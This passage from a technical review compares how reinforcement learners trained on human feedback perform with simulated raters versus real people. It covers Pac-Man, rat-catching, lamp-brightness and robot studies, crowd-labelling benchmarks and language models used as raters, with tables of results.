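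Some raters also changed their habits, which neither SABL nor I-SABL allows for. In the first volunteer study, a rater's strategy changed between the first and second halves of a session 15% of the time. One volunteer rewarded every success at first and later only some, chosen at random, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence was therefore a sign of disapproval early in that session but much weaker evidence of it later.

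### People beat the program at Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues tested the approach behind Advise with 26 volunteers and expected them to do worse than a simulated rater. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched videos of games in which Pac-Man paused after every move. They pressed one button for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results could not come from what they had seen.

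The simulated rater was a program that had learned one way to win every time. It approved moves that matched its own policy and disapproved of all others. Cederborg and colleagues then gave each set of labels to a learner that also received the game score, and averaged the learner's performance over 1,000 games.

| Source of the labels | Score on one board | Score on the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
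| Simulated rater | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Labels from people without special instructions improved the score by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other, while the simulated rater's labels improved it by 18 on both. The simulated rater labelled good moves "bad" when they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people recognised several ways to win and approved of them all.

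The simulated rater always agreed with its target policy, so its consistency, as Advise defines it, was a perfect 1, yet its feedback was less useful than that of people who made mistakes. A rater with a needlessly narrow target can harm learning more than one who sometimes presses the wrong button. Griffith and colleagues' simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they had only one correct action per state.

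A simulated rater that approved every winning move might have beaten the human raters, so the result doesn't show that people are better than any program. The margins of error, between 1 and 7 points, are also too narrow, because Cederborg and colleagues ran the learner 30 times on each person's labels and counted every run as a separate sample. Another 26 people could give noticeably different scores.

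#### What people meant by silence

Cederborg and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change what the volunteers' frequent silences meant. They had everyone judge the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. They told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

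The "no mistake" instruction removed most of the advantage over the simulated rater, while the other instruction made almost no difference. This is probably because people who were told that silence meant approval stopped praising ordinary good moves, which gave the learner fewer explicit labels. Tiredness may have lowered both groups' scores, since these sessions always came last, but it wouldn't explain the gap between them.

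A separate comparison kept the labels fixed and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval worked best, even for volunteers who had been told it would count as criticism. This might be because people usually stay silent when they are satisfied, or because Pac-Man played much better than chance in the videos. Without any feedback from the volunteers, a learner that treated every move in the videos as "good" did better than one that treated every move as "bad".

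The simulated rater gave no feedback on moves it hadn't come across in its own training, whereas a person who presses no button may be satisfied, unsure or distracted, and may show it in other ways. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. The six authors then tried to tell from the faces which of three kinds of object earned the taxi money and which lost it money. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so significantly. Faces seem to carry information about reward, though most people are poor at reading it.

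### When raters don't know the best action

In the rat game the right answer was obvious, so most mistakes were probably slips. Xu He and colleagues tested ABLUF in two tasks where people could be unsure what was best.

In a version of the rat game, 40 people trained a dog to wait at one of six points along an edge. The rat came out most often at one point but also used the neighbouring ones, so people had to learn from experience where the dog should wait. Each person trained ABLUF, I-SABL and a bandit algorithm called UCB, in random order, for at most 15 steps per edge. UCB scores feedback as +1, −1 or 0, adds a bonus to the average score of actions it has rarely tried, and picks the action with the highest total. ABLUF finished in the fewest steps, caught the most rats per step and ended closest to the best policy, and all three differences were significant.

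This test also has some circularity, even though the raters were real, because the design of the game can produce almost exactly the pattern of feedback that ABLUF assumes. The dog's chance of catching the rat followed a bell curve in the distance between them, and the rat's position followed another bell curve around the best point. Someone who praises every catch will therefore praise the best point most often, nearby points less often and distant points hardly ever.

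The other experiment avoids this problem because people judged by their own taste. In a room with an adjustable lamp, 40 students taught each of three methods which of ten brightness levels they liked for reading, watching videos and talking. A fourth method let them set the lamp directly. He and colleagues measured discomfort as the sum of the squared distances, in levels, between each setting and the preferred one.

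| Method | Discomfort per situation | Steps per situation |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Setting the lamp directly | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| I-SABL | 23.2 | 8.2 |
| UCB | 40.5 | 14.7 |

Surprisingly, at least one method of giving feedback beat choosing the lamp's brightness directly. People who set the lamp themselves tended to jump from too bright to far too dark, and then needed more steps to find the middle. I-SABL did slightly worse than direct choice, so in this task feedback was the better option only with a model that allowed for near misses.

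The discomfort scores depend on which level counts as preferred, and He et al. used the level at which the person chose to stop. A student who settled for a tolerable level after three steps would add very little discomfort and few steps to a method's score, even if another level would have suited them better. But students had to stay at the chosen level for a minute before moving on, which should have caught the worst cases.

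He and colleagues also tried to avoid circularity in their simulations. In one set, the raters followed ABLUF's own model, and ABLUF beat I-SABL and UCB, as expected. In another, the researchers drew the probabilities of praise, criticism and silence at random for each action, requiring only that the best action have the highest chance of praise and the lowest chance of criticism. ABLUF won again, which is much better evidence that it tolerates a wrong noise model. The requirement still excludes the most damaging raters, who misunderstand the task and praise a wrong action most often, although He and colleagues call this set the worst case.

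### Simulated raters with built-in mistakes

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons have tried to make their simulated raters more human. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, published a standard set of tests with six such raters. All of them compare clips by adding up the true reward, and five have one weakness or habit each:

- The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total.
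- The stochastic rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close calls.
- The mistaken rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the comparison.
- The skipping rater refuses to answer if both clips are poor.
- The equal rater calls it a tie if the totals are close.
- The short-sighted rater gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a clip of 50 steps, the last seven count for more than all the others together.

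Lee and colleagues tested two existing algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. A standard remedy, which trains the reward model as if every label had a small chance of being wrong, hardly helped. With a four-legged robot, skipped questions and ties led to better results than the oracle's answers, perhaps because an oracle that always picks a winner makes trivial differences look important.

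These tests are less circular than the earlier ones because the algorithms aren't given the simulated rater's weakness. But the mistakes are independent, and each simulated rater has at most one weakness. All six raters also judge clips by total reward, whereas the people in Knox and colleagues' van game seemed to judge by regret.

There is also little evidence for the 10% error rate. Metz and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues assumed the same figure in 2017, in the work that modern RLHF builds on. It is close to the 8.5% for volunteers in the rat game, but the online workers who rated robot clips for Yu and colleagues were wrong about 14% of the time, judging by how often they contradicted themselves. Metz and colleagues add noise to the true reward instead of flipping labels at random, so that most mistakes fall on similar clips. They also had to choose the amount of noise,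 and they call for studies with people to find realistic values.

### Crowd labels and synthetic labels

The most direct way to check a simulated rater is to train the same learner once on the simulated rater's labels and once on people's. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale with about 100 paid workers who had no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers compared pairs of clips from simulated robots, Atari games and driving, while a program generated synthetic labels from the true reward.

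The quality of the crowd's labels depended heavily on how the researchers collected them. In a test on left turns in traffic, accuracy rose when workers saw five worked examples in addition to a task description, and rose again when the researchers discarded labels from work that failed a check against expert answers. With both measures, the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time. Part of that agreement comes from the filter, because it removes people who disagree with the experts.

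For the simulated walking robots, Yuan and colleagues trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two reward model designs. The table gives average scores, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Algorithm and reward model | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |
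| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

In four of the six rows, the source of the labels changed the score by at most a few points. With TD3BC the difference was large, but its direction depended on the reward model. Simulated labels led to higher scores than real users' labels with a simple network, but lower scores with a transformer, so testing only one of these reward models would have given a misleading picture of simulated raters. Each score averages only three training runs per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

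In all five Atari games, crowd labels gave higher average scores than synthetic labels, though the lead was large only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171). In driving, cars trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for synthetic labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people look at a clip as a whole and notice things that a sum of rewards doesn't capture. This explanation is plausible. The result is surprising because the synthetic labels were computed from the same true reward that determined the scores, which should have given them an advantage.

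Labels from real and simulated raters can differ even when the scores are similar. Yuan and colleagues cite a smaller 2023 study by Kim and others in which experts often disagreed with synthetic labels. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, and for some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the screen showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls. Showing the reward probably made their answers more like a simulated rater's, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's preferences move towards whatever score they see.

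A learner may not need real people to rate much as simulated raters do. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one clip from each category and adjusts the reward model until the clips' predicted total rewards are in the right order. The proof that this works assumes ratings without mistakes. When real people rated two robot tasks, their ratings differed considerably from one person to another, but R4 still outperformed an earlier method that tries to fit the boundaries between categories as well as the reward model.

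Studies with people are often too small to be conclusive. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts each spent about two hours comparing robots. They followed a stated rule, so the researchers could count their mistakes, but the sample was too small to give statistically significant results.

### Language models as raters

A language model can give feedback in place of a person using only a description of the task, so nobody has to write down the true reward. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations behind the current ones, to rate images of robots at work. The model first analysed what the robot had done, then rated it on a short scale.

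The resulting robots outperformed those trained by other automatic methods in six of seven comparisons, which covered three robot-arm tasks and four kinds of household chore. On a real robot arm, the approach opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 23% for imitating human demonstrations and 37% for training with a reward given only for success.

The ratings contained mistakes, and too many rating levels hurt performance. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, three worked best for opening a drawer, and four were worse than the best choice in both tasks. The largest improvement came from changing the penalty for a mismatch between the reward model and a rating. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the rating. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few absurd ratings can dominate training. Luu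 and colleagues instead used the absolute error, which can never exceed 2. The error rate in SABL limits the effect of a single label in much the same way.

Luu and colleagues see their results as a sign that such models could replace human raters, but they didn't compare the model's ratings with any person's. They show that the ratings are good enough to train a robot when everyone agrees on what success looks like, as with opening a drawer.

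Predicting what one particular person wants is harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this with people who had chosen between pairs of descriptions as buyers. A language model received some of a buyer's choices, with the buyer's comments on them, and predicted the rest. Its predictions weren't accurate enough to replace the buyers reliably, though the paper suggests that more choices from each person would remove some of the errors.

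The hidden-target view depends on predicting what a particular rater means by "good", which is harder than predicting what most people would call a good answer. A language model may predict the common view correctly and still be wrong about that rater. Asking the model again doesn't help much if it misinterprets the task the same way each time.

The table sets the main results with simulated raters beside those with people.

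| Study | People | Size of task | Result with simulated raters | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loftin and colleagues, SABL | 126, of whom 71 finished | 12 positions, 4 directions | No comparison with numeric learners | Whole policy learned in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for numeric learners |
| Loftin and colleagues, I-SABL | 43, of whom 26 finished | 12 positions, 4 directions | 69 steps against SABL's 153 (192 possible tasks, reward-focused rater) | Whole policy learned in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL |
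| Cederborg and colleagues | 26 | Two Pac-Man boards | Scores of 444 and 372 | Scores of 462 and 413 |
| He and colleagues, dog | 40 | 4 edges, 6 points each | ABLUF best, even with randomly generated raters | ABLUF best on all three measures |
| He and colleagues, lamp | 40 | 3 situations, 10 levels | ABLUF best, even with randomly generated raters | 6.0 steps, against 8.2 for I-SABL |
| Lee and colleagues | None | 4 robot tasks | Often poor when labels contained mistakes | Not tested |
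| Yuan and colleagues, driving | About 100 across all tasks | 3 traffic situations | 63% success | 71% success |
| Luu and colleagues | None | 3 robot-arm tasks, 20 household tasks | Best in 6 of 7 comparisons, with a language model as rater | Not tested |
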